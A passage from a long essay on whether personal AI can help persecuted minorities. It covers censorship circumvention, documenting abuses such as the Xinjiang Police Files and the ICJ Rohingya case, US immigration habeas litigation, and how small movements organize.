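Geneva, a system that researchers at the University of Maryland introduced in 2019, shows how automation can help developers of circumvention tools. Internet traffic travels in small packets, and a censor has to track them to reconstruct a connection. Geneva learns to confuse the censor by splitting, copying, altering or dropping packets. It uses a genetic algorithm, which imitates natural selection. The algorithm tries random combinations of these actions on a real censor, keeps the ones that get through, mutates and combines them, and tries again.

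One trick that works is to send a packet that falsely signals the connection has ended and travels far enough for the censor to see it, but expires before it reaches the website. The censor stops watching while the real connection continues. Geneva found ways to evade censors in China, India and Kazakhstan, including some that human researchers had missed.

A personal AI could plausibly do something similar to Geneva for each user, and could write a new disguise if small tricks stopped working. Geneva succeeded partly because the censors were slow to react. It learns by testing tricks on the censor, so a censor with its own AI could watch the attempts and learn from them too. Geneva also can't help if the censor blocks the server's address or cuts the connection.

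### Borrowing somebody else's protection

Domain fronting, by contrast, worked because censors could not block it without also blocking a popular service. A user's phone appeared to contact a service run by Google or Amazon, while the name of the blocked service was hidden in the encrypted part of the request. Signal used this method in Egypt, Oman, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates. In April 2018, Google and then Amazon moved to stop it. The encryption was still sound, but the companies had never promised to let people use their domains to evade censors.

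Circumvention tools do best when many people in the majority want them too. When Russia tried to block Telegram in 2018, it blocked millions of IP addresses belonging to Amazon and Google and disrupted unrelated businesses, but most Telegram users could still use the app. Russia lifted the ban in 2020. The Open Technology Fund, a nonprofit that the US government has financed, said in 2024 that the VPNs it supports had about 46 million users a month, up from about nine million for much of the previous decade. Tor has typically had at least about two million users a day.

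These numbers are impressive for projects with small budgets, and they are good evidence that a weaker side can keep a contest going for years. But they include all users, among them people who want to watch foreign films. A minority with its own language or sites may benefit less from the large number of other users, because blocking those sites annoys few people outside the minority. Governments can also press companies to remove VPN apps from their stores, or punish people for using them.

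Searching for a working tool is dangerous because the police can offer a fake one. The Iranian unit that disguised its identity-collecting browser extension as a guide to prayer times could as easily have disguised it as a VPN. Offers of AI access can be fake too. Anthropic found a group that sold cheap access to Claude but secretly passed customers' requests to a different model and installed software that stole their login details. That group wanted money, but a police force could set the same trap for members of a minority who can't buy an AI subscription legally.

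### Cutting the connection

Tools that disguise internet traffic don't work without a connection. On January 8, 2026, as protests spread, Iran cut off nearly all of its internet, and monitors measured connectivity at around 1% of its normal level. VPNs stopped working for most people, who would also have been unable to reach an AI assistant running on a company's servers abroad.

Some Iranians stayed online through Starlink, the satellite service of the American company SpaceX, and sent out videos of the crackdown. Activists estimated that smugglers had brought in about 50,000 terminals, roughly one for every 1,800 people. SpaceX reportedly waived its fees. The government searched for the dishes and jammed the signals, which made the service slow or unusable in some places. Satellites therefore let some Iranians keep evading censorship when the shutdown had nearly made that impossible, but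 this access depended on smuggled terminals, signals strong enough to overcome jamming, and one company's willingness to provide the service.

A national shutdown is expensive because it also stops the majority's payments, deliveries and office work. That expense doesn't protect a minority concentrated in one region, because the government can cut off that region alone. After deadly riots in July 2009, China cut most of Xinjiang off from the internet for about ten months while the rest of the country stayed online. India cut off the internet in Kashmir, its only Muslim-majority region, in August 2019, and didn't restore high-speed mobile service throughout the territory until February 2021. In both cases, the businesses that suffered most were in the targeted region.

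### Which precedent AI resembles

Doubling a state's budget would barely help it break a well-made cipher, but it would help it block a VPN, because more money buys faster detection and more servers for probing. Most of the protection that a personal AI could offer is like the VPN in this respect. If the AI rewrites a blogger's posts, the state can run a stronger model on them. If it screens for phishing messages, the state can use its own AI to test new ones until they pass.

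Translating and drafting documents involve no such contest. Neither does helping an elderly man set up Signal correctly, which gives him the full protection of its encryption. If AI eventually makes phone software verifiably secure, as Zuckerberg expects, hacking a phone remotely will also be more like guessing an encryption key than outwitting a security team. But security proofs cover only the software and the kinds of attack that their makers thought to specify.

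The contests also differ in how easily people can recover from a defeat. A person whose VPN stops working can often try another one the next day, so a tool that works 88% of the time is still useful. But if the state identifies the blogger from just one post out of 200, he permanently loses his anonymity.

Circumvention has lasted partly because censors have to let most traffic through, and each crude rule they add breaks something the majority wants. Personal AI could benefit similarly if members of a minority use the same services as everyone else, for the same things. A state would then have reason not to block those services nationwide, because the majority would lose them too. It could still restrict them to people with approved identity papers, which is much harder to do with a cipher that anyone can copy.

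## Documenting abuses

Documenting persecution is largely office work, such as transcribing interviews, translating statements and cataloging videos. An AI can do much of this without having to outperform the state's AI, so Gladstein's argument about the staff that dissidents lack should be strongest here. But a record protects people only if somebody acts on it, and AI also helps states forge records and cast doubt on real ones.

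### From a phone to a courtroom

If a villager films soldiers burning his neighbors' houses, a court may not see the video for years. The *Berkeley Protocol* says courts typically admit online material only if someone can show that it is authentic and account for everyone who has held it, known as the chain of custody. The UN human rights office (OHCHR) and the University of California, Berkeley, completed the protocol in 2022, and it is the main international guide to investigations that use online material. It divides an investigation into six phases: online inquiry, preliminary assessment, collection, preservation, verification and analysis. To collect a video properly, an investigator saves both the file and the page it came from, and computes a hash, a short string of characters that changes if anyone alters even one pixel.

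These rules can endanger the villager. The Engine Room's *Resources for Human Rights Documenters* explains that the International Criminal Court wants digital evidence to come with the identity of its source, and the police would want to get hold of a list of sources.

AI can do little to improve the recording itself beyond reminding a villager to film a landmark and keep the original file. He shouldn't use it to sharpen a blurry face, because the software adds detail the camera didn't capture. In 2024, a judge in Washington State refused to admit an AI-enhanced phone video in a murder case.

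Safe storage depends mostly on encryption and on keeping copies in several places. AI has sometimes made storage less safe. In August 2017, YouTube's new software for detecting extremist content removed thousands of videos documenting the war in Syria. WITNESS, a nonprofit that trains people to film abuses, reports in *The truth cannot be erased* (2026) that platforms also took down graphic footage from Myanmar. Much of the surviving footage was only on refugees' phones. Companies can also remove archiving tools, as Apple did with Eyes Up, an app for videos of US immigration officers.

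AI saves the most labor in transcription and translation, but its mistakes there are also the easiest to miss. *Careless Whisper* (Koenecke et al., 2024) found that OpenAI's transcription model Whisper invented whole phrases or sentences in about 1% of the audio clips tested. More than a third of the inventions were harmful, and some described violence the speaker never mentioned. At that rate, the transcript of a testimony split into 100 clips would have a 63% chance of containing at least one invention, which the defense could use to discredit the witness. Newer systems probably invent less, but someone who knows the language still has to listen to the passages that matter.

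A bad translation can also hide evidence. In 2018, Reuters reported on a Burmese Facebook post that urged people to kill every "kalar", a slur for Rohingya and other Muslims. Facebook's software had translated it as "I shouldn't have a rainbow in Myanmar." An investigator searching the English text for threats would have missed it. Today's models translate Burmese far better. The Rohingya language is harder for them because people seldom write it, which leaves models little text to learn from.

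To verify the video, an investigator has to work out where and when the villager filmed it. A model that can identify a blogger's city from a tram can also help match a hill and a mosque to satellite images. It may confidently name the wrong village, so an investigator should treat its answer as a lead. Deepfake detectors are less reliable than early tests suggested. *Deepfake-Eval-2024* tested detectors on fakes that had circulated online in 2024, and the open-source video detectors scored about 50% lower than on older test sets.

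AI saves the most search time when an archive is huge. In 2020, *MIT Technology Review* described a collection of videos from the war in Yemen that would take one person more than seven years to watch nonstop. Software trained to recognize one type of cluster bomb could search it in about a month. Other archives are small enough for people to search without AI. The Rohingya Genocide Archive, which WITNESS helped to found, holds a little over 600 videos. If they average five minutes, one person could watch them all in about 50 hours. WITNESS gives much of the credit for the collection to the Rohingya archivists' knowledge of the language, geography and violations, which outsiders with good software would not have had.

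### The Xinjiang Police Files

Some of the best evidence of persecution comes from the persecutors' own records. Hackers took the Xinjiang Police Files from police computers in China, including some in detention camps. The files contain 2018 internment details for more than 20,000 Uyghurs aged 15 to 73, according to Ecotextile News' *Shining a light on human rights abuses in Xinjiang*. The researcher Adrian Zenz's paper on the leak, summarized in *Xinjiang Police Files*, describes special police units with military assault weapons and shows guards handcuffing detainees, although the government called the camps vocational centers.

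A state that keeps thorough records to persecute people also creates evidence against itself. AI could make more leaks like this possible by making it easier to break into police computers, and it could read the stolen files much faster than people could. Verification may still depend on people. The BBC asked Uyghurs abroad for the identity numbers of missing relatives and found several of them in the files. A simple search can match the numbers, but exiles will supply them only if they trust the journalists.

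Zenz and 14 news organizations published the files in May 2022, about four years after the events they record. Satellite photos and accounts from refugees and former detainees had already revealed the camps, as the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists (ICIJ) recounts. When ICIJ and its partners published an earlier leak in 2019, the Chinese government called the documents "pure fabrication and fake news".

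The consequences were slight. In August 2022, the UN human rights office concluded that China's treatment of the Uyghurs might amount to crimes against humanity. In October, the UN Human Rights Council voted 19 to 17 against even debating the subject. A US law restricting imports from Xinjiang took effect in June 2022, but President Biden had signed it five months before the files came out.

The persecution of Uyghurs continues in a different form. *The Uyghur Reader*, a digest from the Uyghur Human Rights Project, cites UN experts who say that the mass camps have largely closed but that forced labor continues. Asianet Newsable's *Ex-Chinese cop details Uyghur forced labour, repression in Xinjiang* (2026) reports that a former police officer told *Der Spiegel* about detention quotas and a "carceral pipeline" into prisons. Xinjiang Victims Database's *Life after prison?* (2026) counts 177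 documented deaths among people serving prison terms since 2017.

Publicity may have helped to close the camps. In December 2019, two weeks after the leak they had called fake, officials announced that all the "trainees" had graduated. But by then the courts had sent many people to prison, so the government may have needed the camps less.

### The Rohingya at the International Court of Justice

Evidence of abuses against the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority in Myanmar, had a much larger effect. In *The Gambia v. Myanmar* (2026), the International Court of Justice, the UN court that settles disputes between states, ruled on November 19 that Myanmar had committed genocide against the Rohingya in 2017. The court had never before found a state responsible for genocide. According to *The Rohingya genocide ruling, explained*, the judges accepted an estimate that Myanmar's forces killed at least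 10,000 people. They also found that about 392 villages were partly or wholly destroyed and that more than 700,000 people fled to Bangladesh.

Rohingya people had filmed some of what happened. The Rohingya Genocide Archive downloaded each video with its metadata, hashed it and recorded its origin. In 2020, the archive's founders submitted material to the UN's Independent Investigative Mechanism for Myanmar (IIMM). According to its *ICJ* page, the IIMM then shared material with both sides in the case, including 40 witness statements and nine analytical reports on subjects such as the destruction of Rohingya property and hate speech on Facebook. The lawyers also drew on the IIMM's satellite images at the hearings in January 2026 (IIMM, 2026).

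Myanmar's lawyers argued that the court should assess a report by its source, method, quality and access, and give it no special weight just because it comes from the UN, according to Opinio Juris' *From Fact Finding to Fact Proving at the ICJ* (2026). Myanmar had itself limited access by refusing to cooperate with the investigators. The court gave considerable weight to witness statements and six reports from the Independent Investigative Mechanism for Myanmar because of its demanding methods. An AI could have helped to translate the statements and draft the reports, but their weight depended on trained investigators who could account for how they had worked.

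The vote was nine to six. The dissenting judges had no doubt that Myanmar's forces committed serious abuses, but they thought that forced displacement or collective punishment could also explain them. Genocide requires an intent to destroy the group, and a video of a soldier setting fire to a house doesn't show why he is doing it. AI might help more by finding patterns, for example by checking thousands of images to see whether soldiers burned Rohingya villages and spared nearby villages of other groups. The judgment lists this kind of selective targeting among the factors relevant to intent.

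In February 2018, five months after the killing of ten Rohingya men at Inn Din, Reuters published an investigation into it. The court that later examined Inn Din and other villages took years to rule. Two of the Reuters reporters were already in jail when the investigation was published. They spent more than 16 months there, longer than the seven soldiers convicted of the killings, who served less than a year.

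The Gambia filed its case in November 2019. Two months later, the court ordered Myanmar to prevent genocide and preserve the evidence. Myanmar violated the order to preserve evidence by destroying sites, and WITNESS notes that the government built security bases on some of them. The final judgment came nine years and three months after the military began its campaign.

The ruling requires Myanmar to investigate the crimes, let the Rohingya return and compensate them, and to report on restitution and compensation within two years. The ruling is binding, but the court can only report noncompliance to the UN Security Council, according to ABC News' *In a landmark judgment, top UN court says Myanmar committed genocide* (2026). China and Russia have vetoes there and have protected Myanmar before. AFP's *Myanmar says international court's genocide ruling unfair* (2026) reports that the government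 called the ruling unfair and a "great disappointment".

About 1.2 million Rohingya refugees are still in Bangladesh, and the persecution continued during the case. The UN refugee agency said in July 2025 that up to 150,000 more had arrived in the previous 18 months. Many were fleeing a war between the military and the Arakan Army, a rebel force. By the end of 2024, the rebels had captured most of northern Rakhine, the Rohingya's home region. Human rights groups accuse them of killing Rohingya too. As long as the rebels hold that territory, Myanmar's government can't bring the refugees home safely, even if it decides to obey the court.

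### Forged evidence

A state can discredit a real video by persuading people that it might be fake. The law professors Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron call the benefit that liars get from such doubt the "liar's dividend". Kaylyn Jackson Schiff and colleagues tested it by showing more than 15,000 Americans real political scandals, followed by the politician's false claim that the story was misinformation. The claim won back some support when people had read about the scandal, but it made no clear difference when they had seen a video. That is encouraging for people who film abuses, but the experiments took place between 2020 and 2022, before anyone could make a convincing video by typing a sentence.

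Fakes can also discredit the archive that accepts them. If each of 600 videos has a 0.5% chance of being an undetected forgery, the archive has a 95% chance of containing at least one. To cut that to about 6%, archivists would have to lower the risk per video to 0.01%. A government could also submit a forgery and expose it later, which is a good reason to accept videos only from vetted sources, as the Rohingya archive does.

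States can fake witnesses as well as footage. Anthropic describes a user whom it links with high confidence to officials of the United Arab Emirates (UAE). Foreign governments and UN experts have accused the UAE of arming one side in Sudan's civil war, which it denies. The user set up a front organization that copied the identity of a real Swiss organization and published human rights reports written by the state. The user also had Claude write testimony for two people to deliver at the UN Human Rights Council under the name of a real Sudanese human rights group. Neither speech mentioned the UAE, because the aim was to pass off a government's message as the testimony of independent local witnesses.

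The same user compiled dossiers on UN experts who had criticized the UAE's conduct in Sudan, and ran about 300 fake influencer accounts. Anthropic could not confirm that anybody delivered the testimony. Even so, the case should worry minorities that depend on the council. Writing a plausible fake survivor statement used to take someone who knew the country well, but now an official can have AI write dozens in an afternoon. If diplomats learn to distrust unfamiliar witnesses, real survivors without the backing of a famous organization will suffer most.

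Provenance standards are the main technical response. The best known comes from a coalition called C2PA, whose members include Adobe, Google and Microsoft. A camera that follows the standard computes a hash of each picture and signs it with a secret key. Editing software can then add a signed record of any changes. Anyone can check the signature, and a forger without the key can't imitate it. Signing in the camera gives stronger evidence than hashing a video when it reaches an archive, which shows only that nobody has altered it since.

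A signature still doesn't prove that the scene was real, since someone could stage an attack or film a screen. The system can also fail. In 2025, Nikon revoked its cameras' certificates after a photographer got one to sign a picture it had not taken. Many websites strip signatures. A careless design could also let the police link several pictures to one phone, although Google's Pixel 10 reduces this danger by using a new key for each picture. If signatures become normal, people may distrust genuine videos from the cheap phones most refugees own.

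Signatures would have done little against the UAE-linked operation, because they can show who sent a statement but not who wrote it. Older methods work better, such as phoning the organization on a number you already have and questioning the witness in person. At the Rohingya hearings, the court heard four witnesses and an expert.

### An audience able and willing to act

The Rohingya could not have brought their case themselves, since only states can sue at the International Court of Justice. They needed a government willing to work on it for seven years, and The Gambia did so on behalf of the 57 members of the Organisation of Islamic Cooperation. No government has done the same for the Uyghurs, who are also mostly Muslim. Indonesia, Pakistan and Qatar voted against holding a debate on Xinjiang in 2022, and The Gambia abstained. China has also never accepted the court's jurisdiction over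 genocide cases, so better evidence would not get the Uyghurs the same kind of hearing.

People at home can act sooner than a foreign court, but only if they want to. In December 2019, Aung San Suu Kyi, then Myanmar's civilian leader, went to The Hague to defend the country against the charge of genocide. By then the UN's findings had been public for more than a year. Thousands of people in Myanmar rallied to support her, and her party won the next election by a landslide. Ten times as many reports on the burned villages, produced by an AI, would probably have changed few of those votes.

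Some of Myanmar's majority later changed their minds. After the military seized power in February 2021 and began shooting protesters, people posted apologies to the Rohingya online, and the opposition's shadow government promised the Rohingya citizenship. The evidence about the army's 2017 attacks on the Rohingya was much the same, but the majority had now seen the army attack them too.

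## Using the law

A judge can free someone whom most voters want deported or jailed, so the courts are one of the few places where a minority can win despite being outnumbered. Going to court also takes a lot of reading and writing, which AI does cheaply.

### Preparing a case

Suppose a woman receives a notice, in a language she reads badly, ordering her to appear before an immigration judge. An AI can explain in her own language what the notice means and when she must reply. It can find earlier cases like hers and draft her petition. Before the hearing, it can play the government's lawyer and question her until she notices where her account is unclear.

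A lawyer can use the same AI to take on more clients, and she will usually notice if it recommends an argument that the local judge always rejects. Someone representing herself has nobody to check the AI's work. Senator Schiff's office (2026) reports that from fiscal year 2016 through 2025, US immigration courts ordered removal in 78% of completed cases without a lawyer and 27% of those with one. Lawyers don't cause all of that gap, because they tend to choose strong cases, and 93% of the people ordered removed for missing a hearing had no lawyer. Still, only about 32% of adults in recently completed cases had a lawyer. If AI let those lawyers take twice as many clients, the share would rise to nearly two-thirds, which might do more good than giving chatbots to people with no lawyer.

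Language models sometimes invent court cases. A database kept by the researcher Damien Charlotin lists well over a thousand decisions involving such inventions, many of them in filings by people representing themselves. Lawyers also cite invented cases. In 2025, a British tribunal found that the barrister for two Honduran sisters seeking asylum had done so. This mistake can put an asylum seeker at risk of deportation, which is more serious than the fine or reprimand the lawyer risks.

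Translation errors are harder for an applicant to catch. Asylum officers look for contradictions. *Rest of World* reported in 2023 that a US court rejected an Afghan woman's claim because her written statement didn't match her interviews. She had said she went through an event alone, but translation software had changed "I" to "we". Today's models translate better, and a second model can translate the English back into Pashto for the applicant to check.

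Confidentiality is a problem even when the AI makes no mistakes. The other side normally can't demand to see what a client tells a lawyer. In February 2026, a federal judge in New York ruled that a fraud defendant's exchanges with Claude had no such protection. The same month, a judge in Michigan let a plaintiff representing herself withhold her ChatGPT material from the company she was suing, so the law is unsettled. An immigrant may tell a chatbot how she entered the country, which can determine whether the government may detain her.

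People who help immigrants share this worry. Mokhberi, Das and Ahmed (2026), in *AMINA*, designed an assistant for charities run by Iranian immigrants, many of which send aid to Iran. They interviewed 27 leaders and active members of 17 groups, held a design session with nine people, and showed a mock-up to seven. One interviewee had used a language model to draft in two hours a document that would once have taken two months of exchanges with lawyers. Other legal problems had little to do with drafting. A lawyer told one organizer that the requirements for registering a charity became stricter once "Iran" appeared on the file, and her group gave up. PayPal blocked another group's account after donors mentioned Iran in their comments.

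AMINA was mainly for fundraising, reports and answering false rumors, but participants also considered legal advice. One asked whether Afghans at risk of deportation from Iran would feel safe asking an AI for it. Participants also wanted AMINA to pass requests it couldn't handle to a human volunteer. The AMINA mock-up gave scripted replies, and the researchers recruited through the first author's social media and participants' contacts. The study is therefore evidence of what some organizers want from an AI, but it can't show how well one would work.

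### Habeas petitions in the United States

The largest recent test of legal self-defense is in the United States, where the Trump administration has detained immigrants on a very large scale since 2025. People disagree about whether this is persecution. The administration says it is enforcing immigration law, and Reader Supported News' *How ICE Defies Judges’ Orders to Release Detainees, Step by Step* quotes a Homeland Security spokesperson on "the American people's mandate for mass deportations". Critics say agents single out ethnic groups. Just Security's *immigration detention* page describes sworn statements from a Minnesota lawsuit about violent, warrantless arrests targeting Somali and Latino citizens and legal residents. The litigation is informative either way, because an elected government is trying to remove members of a much smaller group and judges often rule against it.

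Earlier administrations let most noncitizens without criminal records ask for release on bond if agents had arrested them away from the border. The Trump administration reads a 1996 law as denying bond hearings to people who entered illegally, even decades ago, according to the Associated Press article *Supreme Court grants review of Trump administration's mandatory detention policy for immigrants* (2026). Detainees have filed habeas petitions in response, which ask a federal judge to make the government justify their detention.

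The federal courts counted 2,305 such petitions in the year to September 2025, more than five times as many as the year before, according to *Immigrant Bids for Detention Release Jumped Over 400% Last Year* (Bloomberg Law, 2026). *Tracking the Historic Rise of Habeas Cases Filed by Detained Immigrants* (Talbot, Rebala and Astudillo, 2026) counts 100,793 cases from January 2025 to December 1, 2026, with weekly filings peaking in February 2026.

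Most judges have sided with the detainees. By late February 2026, 386 had ruled against the policy and 33 had accepted it, according to a Politico tally cited by Reason (2026). By September, judges had ruled against the administration in about 20,000 of these cases, and nine of 11 appeals courts had rejected its reading of the law, as Villagran (2026) reports in *ICE Says It Can Detain Immigrants as Long as It Wants*.

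A detainee who wins a habeas petition often gets only a bond hearing before an immigration judge. These judges are Justice Department employees, and the administration can fire them. It has dismissed many and replaced some with loyalists, according to an article summarized by Just Security. *The secret habeas files*, from the conservative policy group American Experiment, gives the results of 54 petitions. Federal judges denied 16, ordered release in 20 and ordered bond hearings in 18. At those hearings, immigration judges denied release to 11 people, six were released, and one case was pending. Detainees won 70% of the petitions, but only about half of all the detainees went free. In Michigan, bond denials rose sharply from mid-January 2026, according to Michigan Public (2026).

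People with good cases also lose because courts take too long. *These Judges Take Months to Decide If Immigrants Have Been Unlawfully Detained* (Astudillo, 2026) found that courts in Minnesota often ruled in less than two weeks, while judges in parts of Mississippi and Louisiana usually took three months or more. The government deported some people before a judge could rule, and others gave up. CBS News' *Voluntary departures hit record high as detained immigrants lose hope* reported that in December 2025, 38% of completed removal cases among detained people ended in voluntary departure.

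AI can draft a petition in minutes, but it can't make a judge in Louisiana read it sooner. The petitions filed so far come to about 150 for each of the country's nearly 700 federal trial judgeships. One chief judge called the workload unlike anything in 20 years on the bench, according to Bloomberg Government's *Immigration Detention Cases Weigh on Courts, Months After Spike* (2026). If AI helped every detainee file, the waits could grow.

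The government has not always obeyed the judges. The Marshall Project (2026) reports that it deported a man to Mexico hours after a judge ordered his release. According to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project, some detainees did not get the bond hearings that federal judges had said they were entitled to. Pompilio (2026) counts 1,444 cases since January 2025 in which the government failed to comply with a court order. Some of these failures were minor, such as missing a filing deadline.

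That is roughly 1.4% of all the petitions, or roughly 7% of the 20,000 cases the government had lost over its detention policy by September. The count leaves out violations that no judge recorded. But the government appears to have obeyed most orders, or there would have been little point in filing 100,000 petitions.

The Supreme Court could soon make most of these victories impossible to repeat. On October 1, 2026, it agreed to hear the case of Ricardo Aparecido Barbosa da Cunha, a Brazilian who authorities say entered illegally two decades ago. If the government wins, detainees will lose the argument that has freed the most people, however good their lawyers or AIs are. They could still argue that the policy violates the Constitution.

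### AI on both sides

Dockets don't record how many of the petitions were written with AI's help. In September 2026, three nonprofits launched DetentionHelp, a free website that detainees without lawyers, or their relatives, can use to write a petition. The user answers up to 20 questions, chooses among suggested legal arguments and adds their own story. The site then produces completed forms, a legal memorandum and filing instructions, according to DetentionHelp's *Free help preparing a habeas petition*.

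Human Rights First's launch announcement, *Immigrant Rights Groups Launch DetentionHelp*, doesn't mention AI. A well-made form may be enough to make the most common argument, since hundreds of judges have already accepted that argument. AI should add more when the facts are unusual. DetentionHelp works in English and Spanish, so AI should also add more for detainees who speak only another language, such as K'iche', a Mayan language of Guatemala.

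Detainees don't have their phones, so somebody still has to reach them. Lawyers have taught people held at Adelanto, in California, to challenge their own detention (Barajas, 2026, *Lawyers are teaching immigrants at Adelanto how to challenge their own detentions*). Elsewhere, lawyers and activists have set up "habeas projects" to file petitions for detainees, according to *Lawyers Are Building a New Infrastructure to Fight Trump’s Deportation Machine* (Dhenin, 2026).

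AI has also helped to show how often officials disobey court orders. *Three Hundred Habeas Cases in Which the Government Has Defied Court Orders* (Pompilio and Wittes, April 2026) was the first version of the count that later reached 1,444. Pompilio explains in *Tracking Government Non-Compliance in Habeas Corpus Cases* that the team used Claude to write programs that searched federal dockets for likely violations, and that people then examined each case. Reading that many dockets by hand would have taken a large staff.

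The government's lawyers apparently use AI too. In a Michigan case, they opposed a detainee's petition by citing *Taylor v. Hott*, a nonexistent 2018 appeals court decision. Judge Hala Jarbou concluded that AI had probably produced the citation but imposed no sanctions, according to Techdirt's *DOJ Now Citing Fake AI-Generated Cases To Keep ICE Detainees Locked Up* (2026). The detainee had already won release on a $35,000 bond, but the government had blocked it by appealing.

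Officials who process claims have their own tools. The US immigration service has used software that looks for copied passages in asylum applications. The software can catch fraud, but if thousands of honest applicants have the same chatbot write up their stories, their applications may look copied. In a British pilot, AI summaries of asylum interviews saved officials 23 minutes per case, but 9% of the summaries were inaccurate or lacked references.

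When a minority sues, the government has to answer, which gives the minority an advantage it lacks when police search records. CBS News' *Inundated by thousands of ICE detainee lawsuits, DOJ directs non-immigration attorneys* reports that in November 2026 the Justice Department directed about 2,000 civil litigators to help with detainees' petitions. AI could soon write many of the government's answers and relieve the pressure on its lawyers. Even so, a fair judge can rule for the side with the weaker brief if the law supports that side.

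### Persecution carried out through law

Legal help can protect a minority only if judges are independent of the majority and officials obey the courts. When both conditions hold, a court can overrule voters. In 1922, Oregon's voters approved a law requiring nearly all children to attend public schools, which would have closed the state's Catholic schools. The Supreme Court struck it down in 1925, before it took effect, and the schools stayed open.

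Other rulings come late. Mitsuye Endo was one of about 120,000 people of Japanese descent whom the US government forced from their homes during the Second World War. She filed a habeas petition in July 1942. Officials offered to release her if she stayed away from the West Coast, but she remained in the camp so that her case could continue. In December 1944, the Supreme Court ruled that the government could not detain loyal citizens. Officials had announced a day earlier that Japanese Americans could return to the coast. Endo's case helped to end the detentions, but she was confined for more than two years after filing it.

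Nazi Germany persecuted Jews by law. The Nuremberg Laws of 1935 took citizenship from Jews and banned them from marrying or having sex with non-Jewish Germans. A later decree defined Jews mainly by how many of their grandparents were Jewish. An accurate AI would have told a woman with three Jewish grandparents that the laws applied to her. Appealing to a higher court would not have helped, since in 1936 Germany's highest criminal court widened the ban on sex to cover other sexual acts. By the end of 1938, the government had barred Jewish lawyers from practicing, except for a few it allowed to advise other Jews.

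Legal work saved some people under Nazi rule. In the occupied Netherlands, people whom the authorities had registered as Jews could petition to change their classification, and lawyers helped them assemble evidence of non-Jewish ancestry, much of it false. Hans Calmeyer, the German official who decided these petitions, accepted enough to save roughly 3,000 people, while the Nazis murdered more than 100,000 Jews from the Netherlands. An AI could have prepared many more petitions, but they would have needed an official who believed them or pretended to.

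China's constitution protects religious belief, but the Communist Party controls the courts and can punish lawyers who try to enforce these protections. In a crackdown that began on July 9, 2015, police detained or questioned about 300 rights lawyers and activists. They held Wang Quanzhang, who had defended members of Falun Gong, for more than three years before a court sentenced him to four and a half years for subversion. Yu Wensheng, a lawyer who tried to represent Wang, lost his license and later went to prison. Because the police can't imprison an AI, it could keep explaining the law to believers after their lawyers were in jail. But it couldn't appear in court for them, and the party would still control the judges.

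## Organizing and winning allies

When the government controls the courts, a minority can still try to change what the government or the public wants. To do that, it needs members, money and a way to reach people who don't yet support it. AI makes much of this organizing cheaper, but it can't make a small group large.

### What AI does for a small movement

A banned cultural association with four volunteers can use AI to build a website, translate an appeal into ten languages and find foreign foundations that might fund its work. The Human Rights Foundation's *AI for Individual Rights* program promotes similar uses, such as making apps from plain-language instructions.

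Gladstein recounts in *How AI Agents Are Empowering Human-Rights Defenders* that the Human Rights Foundation mainly studied dictators' use of AI until late January 2026, when it decided to teach dissidents to use AI agents. With a company called Finite, it set up Agent Camp, which the foundation describes as a multi-day, in-person training. Users of its app can choose a leading commercial model, whose maker can read their prompts, or a model in a "trusted execution environment", a sealed part of a cloud computer that hides the conversation from the company running the computer.

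Gladstein, who works for the foundation, gives no count of graduates and no before-and-after figures to support his claim of thousandfold savings. Nobody else appears to have measured the results.

Measurements would be useful because people are poor judges of how much time AI saves them. In 2025, the research group METR gave 16 experienced programmers 246 tasks and let them use AI on a random half. They thought AI had made them 20% faster, but they took 19% longer with it. Today's tools are much better, and the savings on a donor report are probably real. Nicholas Otis and colleagues gave hundreds of small-business owners in Kenya a GPT-4 adviser on WhatsApp. It did not raise profits on average, because owners who were already doing well gained and those who were struggling did worse. Persecuted groups may show the same pattern, with the best-organized ones gaining most.

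Other trainers of activists have been less hopeful than Gladstein. CANVAS, which teaches nonviolent resistance, argues in *Closing the Gap* (2025) that authoritarian governments have gained "a significant upper hand" while activists make do with outdated technology and get training late. The paper came out almost a year before personal agents spread.

Easier organizing may help most with a minority's survival as a community. In the early 1990s, Serbia dismissed Albanian teachers in Kosovo who rejected its curriculum. Kosovo's Albanians then taught several hundred thousand pupils in private houses and other makeshift schools, partly with money from emigrants. An AI could have written and illustrated the textbooks. *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance* (Chenoweth 2020) notes that movements in India, Poland and South Africa also gained strength by building their own institutions. The makeshift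 schools in Kosovo kept education in Albanian going, but Serbian rule ended only after NATO's bombing campaign in 1999.

### Numbers in the street

Ending a persecution through protest usually takes a lot of people. *Why Civil Resistance Works* (Stephan and Chenoweth, 2008) compared 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006 that sought to change a regime, expel an occupier or win independence. Nonviolent campaigns succeeded 53% of the time and violent ones 26%. The paper attributes the difference mainly to participation, since far more people will join a strike or a march than a guerrilla army. Large movements are also better able to win over the people a government depends on. Among campaigns that faced violent repression, large-scale defections by the security forces more than quadrupled the chances of success.

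Chenoweth's "3.5% rule" is the observation that governments rarely survive once 3.5% of the population actively joins a nonviolent campaign at its peak. To reach that threshold on its own, a minority making up 5% of the population would need 70% of its members to take part, counting infants and the very old, and a 1% minority could not reach it. If a tenth of the 5% group marched, about 3.2% of the majority would have to join them.

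The threshold is only a rough guide. Chenoweth points out in *Questions, Answers, and Some Cautionary Updates Regarding the 3.5% Rule* (2024) that most successful movements never reached it and that Bahrain's failed with more than 6% of the population taking part. Most of Bahrain's protesters were Shia, while the monarchy staffs its security forces largely with Sunnis, many of them from abroad, so the protesters had few relatives or neighbors among the police. Stephan and Chenoweth acknowledge in a footnote that this kind of "social distance" could weaken a movement's leverage.

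Movements were already good at gathering crowds quickly before AI could help them do it. According to Chenoweth's 2020 article, the success rate of nonviolent revolutions fell from as high as 65% in the 1990s to less than 34% after 2010, and average peak participation fell from 2.7% of the population to 1.3%. Harvard's Nonviolent Action Lab reports that about 90% of mass movements demanding democracy have been defeated since 2010. Chenoweth partly blames social media, which lets movements gather crowds before they have an organization that can negotiate or keep a strike going. An AI that drafts plans and keeps track of volunteers could help with this, but it could also make it even easier to skip the slow work of building trust.

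*How Strong Is the Evidence for Peaceful Resistance?* (Crabtree and Holbein, 2026) reanalyzes the evidence and concludes that it doesn't clearly show peaceful campaigns succeeding much more often than violent ones. Even if this finding is correct, it doesn't help a small group, which would be outnumbered in a violent campaign too.

### How the public sees minority protesters

Minorities face disadvantages besides their small numbers. Manekin and Mitts (2022), in *Effective for Whom?*, combined data on campaigns with data on the political standing of 220 ethnic groups in 110 countries from 1946 to 2006. They counted a campaign as successful if it achieved all its stated goals within a year of its peak.

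| Type of campaign | Success rate of groups with political power | Success rate of groups excluded from power |
|---|---|---|
| Nonviolent | 50% | 21% |
| Violent | 15% | 7% |

Manekin and Mitts found that excluded groups did worse than other groups with the same kind of goal. So their worse results aren't only because they more often want autonomy or independence, which governments seldom grant.

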